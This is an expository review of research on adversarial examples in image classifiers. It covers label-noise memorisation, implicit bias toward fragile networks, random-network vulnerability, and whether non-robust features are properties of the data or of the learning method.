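Sanyal and colleagues took one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, added random noise to make 4,000 training images, and flipped some of the labels. When the added noise was small, the network could not tell the copies apart well enough to memorise the flipped labels, and it stayed robust. With more noise, it memorised them all. Over a range of flip rates, its test error then stayed close to zero while its error under attack rose sharply. Most of the adversarial examples ended up near mislabelled training images in the network's last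 hidden layer. There were far fewer adversarial examples early in training, when the network had fitted the correct labels but not yet the flipped ones, which agrees with the one-epoch result on the squares. On the full MNIST set of digits, more label noise also raised error under attack sharply and test error much more slowly.

The assumption about balls is hard to check for real photographs. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed it. Their theorem applies to any bounded region C of the input space, with N now standing for the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If the region contains a share μ(C) of the data and

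m ≥ (8N / (μ(C) · η)) · log(2N / δ)

then every classifier that fits the noisy labels is vulnerable at size ρ on at least a quarter of that share. The proof selects the balls that hold enough data and shows that each of them probably receives a mislabelled point.

The theorem's generality limits its use, because N grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. By the paper's estimate, the theorem would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ training images to explain an effect that appears in MNIST with 50,000. A better proof would not help without stronger assumptions, because Paleka and Sanyal also constructed a distribution on a sphere for which some classifier fits an exponentially large noisy sample and remains robust. Explaining why actual networks are vulnerable therefore requires an account of how they fit noise, as with the squares.

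They also tested whether real labelling errors reduce robustness as much as random ones. They trained ResNet34s on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 labelled by people, with error rates of about 9% and 40%, and compared them with networks trained on random errors at the same rates. The random errors reduced robustness more on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. This is probably because people mislabel unusual images, which have few similar images near them that the wrong label could make vulnerable. The 10% random noise in the squares is therefore more harmful than the label errors in most datasets. Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets, but concluded that removing them would not make networks robust.

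The same conflict occurs in linear models. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied models with more parameters than data points. They proved that in the benign-overfitting setting, the smallest-norm model that fits noisy data is always vulnerable, even when the true function is robust. Ridge regression penalises large weights, but under suitable conditions no penalty strength makes both the ordinary and the adversarial error small.

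### Fragile solutions to clean data

Networks can become vulnerable even without wrong labels in their training data. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Their training set has m points in d dimensions, all of length √d and nearly perpendicular to one another, with a fixed share in each of two classes. They constructed a network that classifies every point correctly and withstands perturbations of order √d, the best possible because the points are only about that far apart. They also proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps, once it fits the training labels, converges towards a network that a perturbation of order √(d/m) can fool.

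Their example uses d training points, one along each axis, with half in class +1 and half in class −1. Two networks each have one unit per point, and each unit adds to the output or subtracts from it according to its point's class. For the point xᵢ and an input x, the units compute

- robust network: max(0, 2xᵢ·x/d − 1)
- fragile network: max(0, xᵢ·x/d)

Both networks output exactly +1 or −1 on every training point. In the robust network, the units that belong to other points receive an input of −1, so they stay off under a small perturbation. In the fragile network, they receive exactly 0, so even the smallest perturbation in the right direction turns them on.

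Adding 4/d times the sum of all the class −1 points to a point of class +1 makes each of the d/2 negative units in the fragile network output 4/d. Together they subtract 2, so the network's output falls from 1 to −1. This perturbation has length 2.8 regardless of d. The robust network withstands any perturbation shorter than √d/2, which is 27.7 for inputs with 3,072 dimensions.

Training leans towards the fragile kind because of a known tendency of gradient descent. With the usual losses, it moves towards networks that satisfy the first-order conditions for this problem:

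minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point

It looks for small weights that still put each training point on the right side by a fixed margin. The fragile network has smaller weights and needs no offsets, so it does better by this measure. Vardi and colleagues proved that every network satisfying the conditions has the same weakness. Each unit's weights are a weighted sum of training points, and moving an input against the vector Σ yᵢxᵢ pushes all the units in a harmful direction at once.

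The theorem covers only attacks on the training points, and the training set must be fairly small. It can have on the order of d points if they are almost exactly perpendicular, but only about √d if they are random. In experiments with up to d^1.5 random points, a single small perturbation still changed the prediction for every point at the margin, and at least 92% of the points were at the margin. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

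Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to unseen test points and much larger training sets. Their data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres μⱼ, and all points in a cluster have the same label. A network with one unit per cluster classifies almost everything correctly and withstands perturbations of up to √d/8. Gradient descent instead converges towards a network that also classifies new points well but fails under a perturbation of order √(d/k) along

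u = Σ yⱼμⱼ

The robust network responds to only one cluster direction near any given input, whereas the trained one responds to all k of them.

Unlike Nakkiran's perturbations, these transfer between networks. The same vector, either added or subtracted, fools every network that this kind of training can produce, whatever its width or starting weights, and it works on almost every input. A failure of training can therefore produce adversarial examples that transfer perfectly, as long as all the networks fail in the same way.

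The result also weakens the claim that the data contain nothing brittle. Frei and colleagues proved that the sign of u·x gives the right label for nearly every input. By the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, u·x is therefore a useful feature, but a non-robust one, because a perturbation of order √(d/k) can reverse its sign. It is the sum of many robust features. The clusters allow both a robust solution and a brittle one, and the network is vulnerable because training favors the brittle one. Vardi and colleagues' setting is a cleaner case of a bug, because the labels there can be completely random, as they were in the experiments. The vector Σ yᵢxᵢ then describes the training sample and doesn't help classify anything else.

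This mechanism can explain only a limited amount of fragility. The trained network is less robust than the best one by a factor of about √k, where k is the number of clusters, and the assumptions allow k to be at most d/10. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the limit is about 300 clusters and a factor of about 17, ignoring constants that the theorem does not specify.

### Averaged features and finer labels

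Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, analysed gradient descent on similar clusters and proved that every hidden unit that adds to the score for the positive class ends up pointing at the average of all the positive cluster centres, and likewise for the negative class. This settled a conjecture by Min and Vidal for their setting. The averages separate the classes perfectly on ordinary data, but they are as fragile as the vector u.

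If the labels cause the vulnerability, finer labels should help, and Li and colleagues proved that they do. When each training point is labelled with its cluster, gradient descent makes each unit learn a single cluster centre, and the two-class classifier built from those units withstands perturbations of order √d. Finer labels alone don't guarantee this robustness. The paper also describes a fragile network that fits the cluster labels, but gradient descent avoids that solution.

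The proofs assume that d is at least of order k¹⁰. For ten clusters, that would mean billions of dimensions if the unstated constant is near 1. The averaging still appeared in a simulation with ten clusters and only 3,072 dimensions. For a test on photographs, the researchers merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. A ResNet18 trained on the ten original labels was more robust at the two-group task than one trained on the two merged labels. Sanyal and colleagues had already found that a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-100's detailed classes was more robust at telling apart the broader categories than one trained on those categories.

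Both experiments suggest that coarse labels make networks more fragile than they need to be, but not that coarse labels are the main cause of fragility. Ilyas and colleagues trained their standard network on all ten CIFAR-10 labels, and it still misclassified every attacked image.

Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, used data closer to real images, made up of patches. A few patches contain a strong feature of the class, such as a cat's ear, and many contain a weak one, such as a texture. An attacker can overwrite the weak features but not the strong ones. The network could reach near-zero training loss using either kind, but Li and Li proved that standard training mainly learns the weak features. Early in training, the network learns each kind at a rate that depends on the sum, over the patches, of the feature's strength raised to a power. In their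 simulation the power is 3, with one strong patch of strength 2 and fifteen weak patches of strength 1. The sum is 8 for the strong feature and 15 for the weak one, so the network learns the weak one faster.

The attack in their proof replaces the weak features of one class with those of another. It transfers between networks because it does not depend on the particular network. But these data contain useful non-robust features by design, so the result fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues. It adds a reason why networks would learn such features even when robust ones are available.

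### Fragile before training

Some networks have adversarial examples before they are trained. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Daniely and Schacham proved that, for almost any d-dimensional input x, following the gradient flips the sign of the output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

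The reason is easiest to see in a linear function f(x) = w·x, where w is a random vector of length 1 and x has length √d. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so |f(x)| is typically only about 1. Moving x along w by slightly more than |f(x)| changes the sign of the output. With 3,072 dimensions, x has length 55, so the move is about a fiftieth of the length of x. The rest of the proof shows that the gradient of a random network stays large throughout a neighbourhood of x, so the output keeps changing until it crosses zero.

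*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) removed the requirement that layers shrink, which Bubeck and colleagues had already done for two-layer networks. The new theorem covers any fixed depth, if the widths are not too unequal, and shows that a single step along the gradient finds an adversarial example. The step works because the gradient hardly changes near the input x, which makes the network almost linear there. The depth has to be limited because, if it grows fast enough with the number of dimensions, a random network computes nearly the same output for every input, and there is no sign change to find.

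The perturbations for random networks should be the most specific to one network of any in these theorems. Two networks with independent random weights have nearly perpendicular gradients, so a small step that flips one network's prediction should barely affect the other's. The random-network results are also the furthest from practice, because an untrained network has not learned to make correct predictions that an attack could change. Daniely and Schacham also attacked networks of two to eight layers trained to tell odd from even MNIST digits. With the images scaled to length 28, moving a few units was enough to change the prediction for most of 1,000 examples. That fits the theory, but training could have produced the same fragility in other ways. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear for their argument to apply.

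### Directions in which the data do not vary

A trained network can keep part of its random initialization. When gradient descent updates a first-layer unit that takes the whole image as input, it adds some multiple of each training image to the unit's weights. These updates never change the component of the weights along a direction perpendicular to every training image. That component keeps its initial random value unless something else shrinks it, such as a penalty on large weights.

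In an invented example, each image consists of two numbers, a brightness u that is +1 or −1 according to the class and a number r that is always 0. A network with the score u + 20r classifies every image correctly, and ordinary data can't reveal the weight of 20 because r never varies. An attacker who can change each number by 0.1 can lower the score of a +1 image from 1 to −1.1. This vulnerability is a bug in both senses, because changing r removes no useful feature and a new network trained on the altered images would learn nothing from r that helps it classify ordinary ones. Whether the attack transfers to other networks depends on where the weight on r came from, and independent random initializations would give different weights.

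The boundary between the classes separates the data correctly but tilts so far that it passes close to them in a direction in which the data do not vary. Tanay and Griffin named this boundary tilting in 2016. CIFAR-10 has many more training images than dimensions, so it probably has few directions with no variation, but there can be many in which the images vary very little and training does little to correct the tilt. The theorems of Vardi and Frei describe a different source of fragility. They apply in the limit of endless training, where the learned part of the weights outgrows the initial part, and their perturbations are sums of training points or cluster centres.

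Wrong labels can make such directions more dangerous. Paleka and Sanyal give an example in which all the data lie on a line in a plane and a few points have the wrong label. One type of classifier confines each error to a tiny interval on the line and stays robust. Another type puts a T-shaped region around each mislabelled point. The narrow stem touches the line at that point, and the wide head hangs above its correctly labelled neighbours, so a small push off the line moves any of them into the head. With T-shaped classifiers, about 1/η training points are enough to make a constant share of the data vulnerable, instead of the astronomical number in the general theorem. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that this illustrates what neural networks may be doing. They conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, the number of training points needed grows only polynomially with the input dimension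 and the width, which would bring it much closer to the size of real datasets.

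## Whether a non-robust feature is a property of the data

Asking whether an adversarial example is a bug or a feature assumes that only some datasets contain non-robust features. The cluster data in the last section already gave reason to doubt this. Every feature one would naturally name in that data is robust, yet a sum of those features meets the definition of a non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features "inherent to the data distribution". Nakkiran replies that their definition cannot support this claim, because every distribution has features that meet it.

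### A definition that every dataset satisfies

The trouble comes from letting any function at all count as a feature. Suppose an input is a single number x, which is always +1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1, and the attacker can change it by 0.1. Compare two features:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = x if x is exactly 1 or −1, and −x everywhere else

Both f and g always equal the label on the data, so each has a usefulness of 1. The attacker can lower f from 1 only to 0.9, so f is robust. Moving x from 1 to 1.1 changes g from 1 to −1.1, so g is a useful non-robust feature. The data themselves are not brittle, since the two classes are 2 apart and the attacker's budget is 0.1.

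Nakkiran points out that every robust feature has a non-robust twin like g. The construction doesn't need isolated data points, because close to any input there are other inputs that the data hit with probability zero, and the twin can change sign on those. Even his black and white squares, which he designed to have no brittle direction, have a non-robust feature by this definition. In a white image, every number lies between 0.9 and 1.1. One such feature is a function that gives an image's colour when all 3,072 numbers lie within the range for that colour, and the opposite colour otherwise. About a tenth of the numbers in any image lie within 0.01 of the edge of their range, so changing one of them by 0.01 is enough to flip the output.

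The prediction of any accurate two-class network that an attacker can reliably fool is itself a useful non-robust feature, because it matches the label on ordinary data and stops matching it under attack. Read literally, the claim that "adversarial examples exploit useful non-robust features" is therefore true of every successful attack on an accurate classifier, including the perturbations that Nakkiran built as pure bugs.

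He asks instead for an intrinsic definition, one that depends on the geometry of the data distribution and not on the family of classifiers or the training sample, and he knew of no satisfactory one. The nearest thing in the original paper is a theorem about two classes that form Gaussian clouds with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the data spread in each direction. Ilyas and colleagues calculate how much an attacker can raise the loss of a model that has learned μ and Σ perfectly. A direction in which the data have variance σ² contributes

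(1 + 1/(Cσ² − 1))² − 1

where C sets the penalty on the attacker for large perturbations. If Cσ² is 6 in each of two directions, the total is 0.88. If it is 2 in one and 10 in the other, the total is 3.23, although the overall variance is the same. The narrow direction does nearly all the damage, because a change that is small by the attacker's measure is large compared with the spread of the data.

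This quantity depends only on the data and the attacker. But the formula doesn't contain μ, so a narrow direction in which the two classes coincide counts as much as one that separates them. The loss measures how improbable the altered input is under the model, not whether a classifier gets it wrong. The theorem therefore identifies brittle directions but doesn't establish that they are useful, which is the point in dispute.

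### Contaminated features

Goh found a different problem while looking for non-robust features in real images. He restricted himself to linear features, which multiply the input by a list of weights a and divide by the standard deviation of the result. Their robust usefulness is

E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖* / ‖a‖_Σ

The first term is ordinary usefulness. In the second, ‖a‖* is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the weighted sum, and ‖a‖_Σ is the sum's standard deviation over the data. Goh computed both terms for the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10's photographs of trucks and frogs. The finer-grained directions were less robust and less useful, and he found no single direction that was both useful and non-robust.

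He could build such features by combining directions in two ways. The first adds up many weak, brittle signals, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. If 100 signals each match the label 60% of the time, independently of one another, each has a usefulness of only 0.2, but their sum has a usefulness of 0.90.

The second way mixes a robust useful feature with a brittle useless one. In the invented images from the first section, the brightness u matches the label 90% of the time, and the noise n is 0.05 or −0.05 with equal probability. The feature u + 40n, divided by its standard deviation of 2.24, has a usefulness of 0.8/2.24, or 0.36, all of it due to brightness. An attacker who can change each number by 0.1 can shift the sum by 4.1, which lowers the robust usefulness to −1.48. The feature therefore meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, even though the noise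 that makes it brittle doesn't help predict the label. Engstrom and colleagues later called such features "contaminated".

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their definition allows contaminated features but argued that the shifted version of the relabelled-dataset test shows that such features don't explain the results. The invented images illustrate the argument. When an attacker moves an image of class +1 to class −1 by exploiting u + 40n, the noise changes sign, while the brightness barely changes and still indicates class +1. A new network trained on the altered image with the label −1 can learn that the noise predicts the label, which is useless on ordinary images, or that brightness predicts the opposite of the true class, which is worse. Neither rule would classify more than half of ordinary images correctly, whereas the networks in the actual experiment scored far above chance.

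The reply refutes the claim that contamination explains everything, but Ilyas and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they write that their experiments preclude such constructions. A single perturbation can both exploit contamination and change a brittle but useful pattern, in which case the new network would get an intermediate score. Nakkiran's rerun with ordinary L-infinity attacks, where the visible content outweighed the perturbations, is compatible with such a mixture. His own perturbations produced a low score, as one would expect from contamination alone.

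The reply also depends on what kind of learner is used in the test. In the two-point example, an attack on g moves x from 1 to 0.9 and labels it −1, and moves −1 to −0.9 and labels it +1. A new learner limited to x and −x will pick −x and get every ordinary input wrong. A learner limited to g and −g will pick g, which fits the altered data, and get every ordinary input right. The perturbations and the data are identical in both cases, but only the learner limited to g and −g finds a feature in them. A good score on the relabelled-dataset test therefore shows that the second network generalises from the data in the same way as the first. This could be because of the data or because the two networks are alike.

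### Counting only what a network learns

The natural fix is to exclude functions like g because no ordinary network learns them. Mouton and colleagues do this by defining a useful feature as one "learned by f", where f is the classifier under study. Ilyas and colleagues do something similar in practice by using the outputs of a deep network's last hidden layer as its features.

This removes the vacuity, but it makes a feature depend on the learner as well as the data. The same data can then have a non-robust feature for one training method and not for another. *Feature Purification* proves that, for certain two-class data, ordinary training of a two-layer network produces non-robust features and adversarial training makes them robust. Ilyas and colleagues also mention data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but training with any standard loss leads to one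 that is accurate and fragile. A perturbation could even be a feature for one network design and a bug for another, as may have happened with ResNet-18 and VGG-16, which learned very differently from the same altered images.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, worked out a version of the repair in detail. As a network becomes infinitely wide and its training steps infinitely small, training turns into a calculation with an exact solution. The solution uses a kernel Θ(x, x′), which measures how much a training step on image x′ changes the output for image x, and which the network's design fixes before training starts. For training images X with labels Y, the trained network is a sum of parts

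fᵢ(x) = (1/λᵢ) · Θ(x, X) vᵢ vᵢᵀ Y

where vᵢ and λᵢ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the table of kernel values between all pairs of training images. Each part is a feature. There are only as many as there are training images, so the list is finite and leaves no room for arbitrary twins.

They measured each feature's accuracy on unseen images with and without a one-step attack. In CIFAR-10 images of cars and aeroplanes, many features were useful but not robust, and these looked like noise to a person. The features with the largest eigenvalues, which training fits first, tended to be robust. One of them seemed to represent an image's dominant colour and another its horizontal edges.

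This method can also compute adversarial examples from the network's design and the training images, without knowing any weights. Tsilivis and Kempe used such examples to reduce the robust accuracy of wide two-layer networks to 0%, so those networks' fragility cannot be due to their random starting weights. It could still come from chance patterns in the training sample, since the kernel features depend on the sample as well as the distribution.

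Tsilivis and Kempe describe the features as surprisingly consistent across designs, which would make the dependence on the learner less troublesome. The comparison they display is weak evidence that different designs share their non-robust features, because it covers only the first five features of seven kernels for one picture of a car, and the first features are mostly robust. They also tried to build a robust classifier by keeping only the robust features, but could not do so without losing nearly all accuracy. Features that each withstand an attack can evidently combine into a fragile classifier, as they did in the cluster data, so sorting features one by one doesn't show where a network's vulnerability comes from.

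Researchers who generate their own data can avoid the problem by specifying the features and which of them are robust. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) assigns high amplitude to robust features and low amplitude to non-robust ones, makes the non-robust ones more numerous, and describes the arrangement as an approximation. Researchers can't do this with photographs, which don't come with a list of features.

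### Two responses to one pattern

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, use "pattern" for something in the images, such as the presence of a stop sign, and "feature" for the way a classifier measures it. The word "feature" is often used for both, but in this paper only the classifier's measurement can be robust or non-robust. They suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of patterns that people also recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose, rather than to separate statistical quirks of the dataset.

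To test this, they trained networks on relabelled datasets, where only non-robust features should help, and tested them on images in which only robust features should help. They made each test image by changing an unrelated photograph until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the image they wanted to imitate. If non-robust features responded to entirely different patterns from robust features, the networks trained on relabelled data should have scored near chance. The table gives these networks' accuracy on test images made using networks adversarially trained with increasing L2 budgets. Chance is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on ImageNet-9, a set of small photographs of nine kinds of animal.

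| Training images | ε = 1/16 | ε = 1/4 | ε = 1/2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random targets | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, shifted targets | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9, random targets | 24.3% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9, shifted targets | 23.2% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

The rows for random targets are weak evidence, because Goh's linear classifier reached about the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 from robust feature leakage alone. The shifted targets control for leakage, and Springer and colleagues argue that accuracy should then fall below chance unless robust and non-robust features overlap. The networks did only slightly better than chance on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet-9 result is more persuasive, because accuracy was about twice chance for every budget.

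The test images were made by changing photographs to suit an adversarially trained network, and both results assume that this left all other patterns unchanged. If the process also added some faint texture typical of the class, a network could score above chance by using that texture, and the experiment would show only that the test images contained it. So the evidence for entanglement is suggestive, and stronger for the animal photographs than for CIFAR-10.

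If non-robust features belong to the data, two standard networks trained on the same photographs should share most of them. In the same experiments, a standard ResNet50 scored 58.3% on test images rebuilt from another standard ResNet50, but 79.9% on images rebuilt from a network adversarially trained with the tiny budget of 1/16. Targeted adversarial examples followed the same trend. Those made with a standard ResNet50 largely failed to make networks of other designs predict the target class, while those made with the slightly robust network succeeded far more often.

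Springer and colleagues infer that robust features are more universal than non-robust ones. But their slightly robust network was trained with a budget of 1/16, an eighth of the one Ilyas and colleagues used, and the attacks had a budget of 2. Much of what the network had learned was therefore still non-robust by ordinary standards. A little adversarial training may mainly remove sensitivities peculiar to one network and leave brittle features that other networks share. If so, a standard network has both kinds of sensitivity, and only the shared kind is a good candidate for a property of the data.

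### Artefacts

A pattern that depends on the learner need not be a mistake. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, proposes that some non-robust features may be artefacts, systematic products of the way a method processes data. His examples include lens flares in photographs and the Gibbs phenomenon in signal processing. When one approximates a signal that has a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots beside the jump by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The original signal has no overshoot, so the overshoot misleads anyone who wants to know the signal's height, but it reliably marks where the jump is and can be used to locate it.

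Buckner connects the question to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald found so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", but nobody expects blue emeralds. Like "grue", the function g matches f on everything observed and differs from it elsewhere, so logic and data give no reason to prefer f to g.

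W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive, which gives some reason to trust "green". Buckner observes that this doesn't show that features people fail to notice are useless for prediction. In a field such as protein folding, where networks predict far better than earlier methods, science might advance by using features that nobody can grasp. He argues that researchers need a theory of which of these features are artefacts before relying on them.

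Buckner takes "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to humans, but the formal definition mentions only a perturbation budget, and a feature can meet one definition without meeting the other. He himself cites an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which altered images misled people who had little time to look. Buckner (2021) also argues that a network's classification of an adversarial example may be correct. If the image is a slightly altered photograph of a dog, "cat" is still the wrong label, because the alteration doesn't change the true class. But the network may have correctly detected a pattern that is more common in photographs of cats.

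Shared artefacts could also explain a positive result in the relabelled-dataset test. Two similarly built cameras produce similar lens flares, and two convolutional networks may produce similar artefacts for the same reason. The second network could then learn from the first one's perturbations even if a very different learner could not. Ilyas and colleagues used five network designs, but all were image classifiers trained in the same way. Contaminated features are a simpler case, because one can do without them. Brightness alone has a usefulness of 0.8, more than twice that of its mixture with noise.

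### Natural jammers

If non-robust features arise from an interaction between images and networks, they should sometimes cause errors on unaltered photographs. Zhang and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing standard networks with adversarially trained (robust) ones on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. In their main comparisons, the standard network was wrong and the robust one right on 4.3% to 5.0% of the images. Zhang and colleagues call these images "jammed" and attribute the errors to fine detail that misleads the standard network. The reverse was more common. For a ResNet-50, only the standard network was right on 10.0% of the images, while only the robust one was right on 4.28%.

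After blurring removed the fine detail, the standard ResNet-50 classified 31.8% of its jammed images correctly. Some of this recovery comes from how the images were selected, because the network had misclassified all of them and any change to its answers could only raise the score. The same blurring made it misclassify 14.9% of the images that both networks had classified correctly. Zhang and colleagues do not report a comparison between two standard networks trained from different random starts, which would also disagree on some images. That comparison is needed to separate the effect of misleading detail from ordinary instability.

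They then moved the fine detail of jammed images onto images that both networks classified correctly. The standard network gave the new image the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, compared with 0.1% for picking one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random. Putting a jammed image back together from its own parts preserved the error 99.9% of the time. The fine detail therefore has its effect only in combination with the coarse shapes of its own image. This is evidence against picturing a non-robust feature as a texture that can be moved between images, but not against the formal definition, which lets a feature depend on the whole image.

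The affected images also mostly differ from one network to another. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of jammed images as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. When they kept the same standard network and changed only the robust network's budget, the overlap was 0.40 to 0.47. Between network designs it was typically below 0.15, partly because that comparison changes both networks. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.02, so an overlap near 0.15 would still mean that some photographs are harder for standard networks in general.

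Trimming 2% from the edges of every photograph and enlarging the rest to the original size changed which images were jammed almost as much as changing the robust network's budget did. Of the 2,140 jammed images, 738 stopped being jammed, and 873 others became jammed. The trimmed photographs show practically the same objects and textures, so it is hard to regard being jammed as a property of a photograph. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the model and the data together.

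## Whether non-robust features stay useful under other training methods

If non-robust features depend on the learner as well as the data, a sufficiently different learner may not find them. In the relabelled-dataset tests described so far, the new networks sometimes differed from the first in design, but all of them learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features taken from a supervised network were much less useful to networks trained without labels. They concluded that such features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts" and not real features.

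### Four learning paradigms

A learning paradigm is a way of training defined by its objective. Each of the four paradigms in the study produces an encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation.

- Supervised learning trains the network to predict each image's label.
- SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning, makes two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each image. It trains the encoder to give those two copies similar representations and to give other images different ones.
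- MAE, a form of masked image modelling, hides most of an image and trains the network to fill in the missing patches.
- DDPM, a diffusion model, adds random noise to an image and trains the network to estimate that noise so that it can remove it.

The last three are self-supervised, so they need no labels. Researchers usually judge their encoders by linear probing, which means freezing the encoder and training a linear classifier, called a head, to predict labels from the encoder's representations. The head can only take weighted sums of a representation's values, so its accuracy shows how directly the representation encodes the class.

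### Measuring usefulness across paradigms

Li and colleagues redefine a feature as a filter g that turns one image into another, for example by keeping only the edges. They train an encoder f under paradigm T on the filtered images, and define the usefulness of g on a dataset D as the accuracy of the best head p:

U(g, D, T) = max over p of the accuracy of p(f(x))

Some paradigms give worse classifiers than others even when they train on unfiltered images. To allow for this, relative usefulness divides by U(D, T), the accuracy under the same paradigm with unfiltered images:

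RU(g, D, T) = U(g, D, T) / U(D, T)

Cross-paradigm relative usefulness is the smallest of these ratios across all the paradigms considered, so a feature counts as truly useful only if it does well under every one.

For example, the non-robust features of CIFAR-10 had a relative usefulness of 0.433 under contrastive learning. In another experiment in the paper, a contrastive encoder trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images scored 78.5%. If the same baseline applies here, accuracy with the non-robust features was about 34% (0.433 × 78.5%). Random guessing gets 10%, a ratio of 0.127, so even useless features would score above zero.

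They made the filtered images much as Springer and colleagues made their test images. They changed an unrelated image until a trained classifier responded to it as it did to a training image x, then gave the changed image x's label. For the robust dataset, they used an adversarially trained classifier and did not limit the change. For the non-robust dataset, they used a standard classifier and limited the change to an L2 norm of 0.5. They trained both the encoders and the heads on these images and tested them on ordinary ones. Their second dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, has 200 classes.

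| Paradigm | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, non-robust | Tiny-ImageNet, robust | Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Masked image modelling | 0.896 | 0.307 | 0.691 | 0.134 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Minimum, as reported | 0.791 | 0.307 | 0.672 | 0.134 |

On CIFAR-10, a supervised network did slightly better with the non-robust features than with the robust ones. Under the other three paradigms, the robust features did much better. The reported minimums for Tiny-ImageNet don't match the entries above them, whose lowest values are 0.691 and 0.074. Correcting the minimums would widen the gap.

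The paper's description of non-robust features as "largely useless" under self-supervised learning is too strong for CIFAR-10, where their accuracy of 34% is more than three times chance. They probably beat chance on Tiny-ImageNet too, although their accuracy there is only 0.074 times what the contrastive encoder scores after training on ordinary images. Chance is 0.5%, so they beat it if that encoder scores more than 6.8%.

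### A faint signal in an unrelated photograph

Besides robustness, the two datasets differ in how much their images could be changed. An image in the non-robust dataset is an unrelated photograph plus a perturbation of length 0.5. Spread over the image's 3,072 values, that perturbation amounts to about 0.13% of the typical variance in a CIFAR-10 image. The robust images had no such limit, so they could come to look like the class on their label.

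The self-supervised encoders are trained without labels. Suppose a photograph of a frog has a perturbation for "truck" and the label "truck". A supervised network lowers its loss by using the perturbation, since nothing else in the image predicts the label. A self-supervised encoder's loss doesn't depend on the label, so the encoder learns mostly about the frog. The head then has to predict "truck" from a representation that mostly describes a frog. In the robust dataset, an image labeled "truck" looks like a truck, so the head can predict the label even if the encoder learns only the visible content.

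Training a model to reconstruct images can reward learning brightness far more than learning texture, even when texture predicts the label better. In the invented images, brightness u is +1 or −1 and texture v is +0.05 or −0.05. Ignoring brightness adds 1 to the squared error per image, while ignoring texture adds only 0.0025, which is 400 times less. Masked image modelling and diffusion both minimise squared errors of this kind.

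The low scores therefore show only that self-supervised encoders make little use of a faint signal when the rest of the photograph is unrelated to it. The signal may still be useful in ordinary photographs, where the faint patterns and the visible ones usually indicate the same class.

### Features taken from self-supervised networks

A second set of experiments partly avoids this problem. Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from the self-supervised networks by altering random noise instead of photographs. For the contrastive encoder, they changed a noise image until its representation was close to that of a chosen CIFAR-10 image and far from those of the others. For the other two networks, they changed it until the network's output pointed to the chosen image even after masking or further noise. They then trained new networks under each paradigm. The table gives percentage accuracy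 on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

| Features taken from | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7 | 60.0 | 10.1 | 13.7 |
| Masked-modelling network | 12.0 | 21.7 | 22.2 | 15.5 |
| Diffusion network | 14.1 | 14.1 | 18.1 | 31.1 |

The contrastive learner reached 60.0% after training on images that look like random noise to a person, while a supervised network trained on the same images reached only 18.7%. This gap is the best evidence in the paper that the usefulness of non-robust features depends on the training method. The images contained no photographic content to compete with the signal, the signal predicted the labels used to train the supervised network, and both learners were ResNet-18s. Training time may account for some of the gap, because the supervised network trained for 50 epochs and the contrastive one for 2,000.

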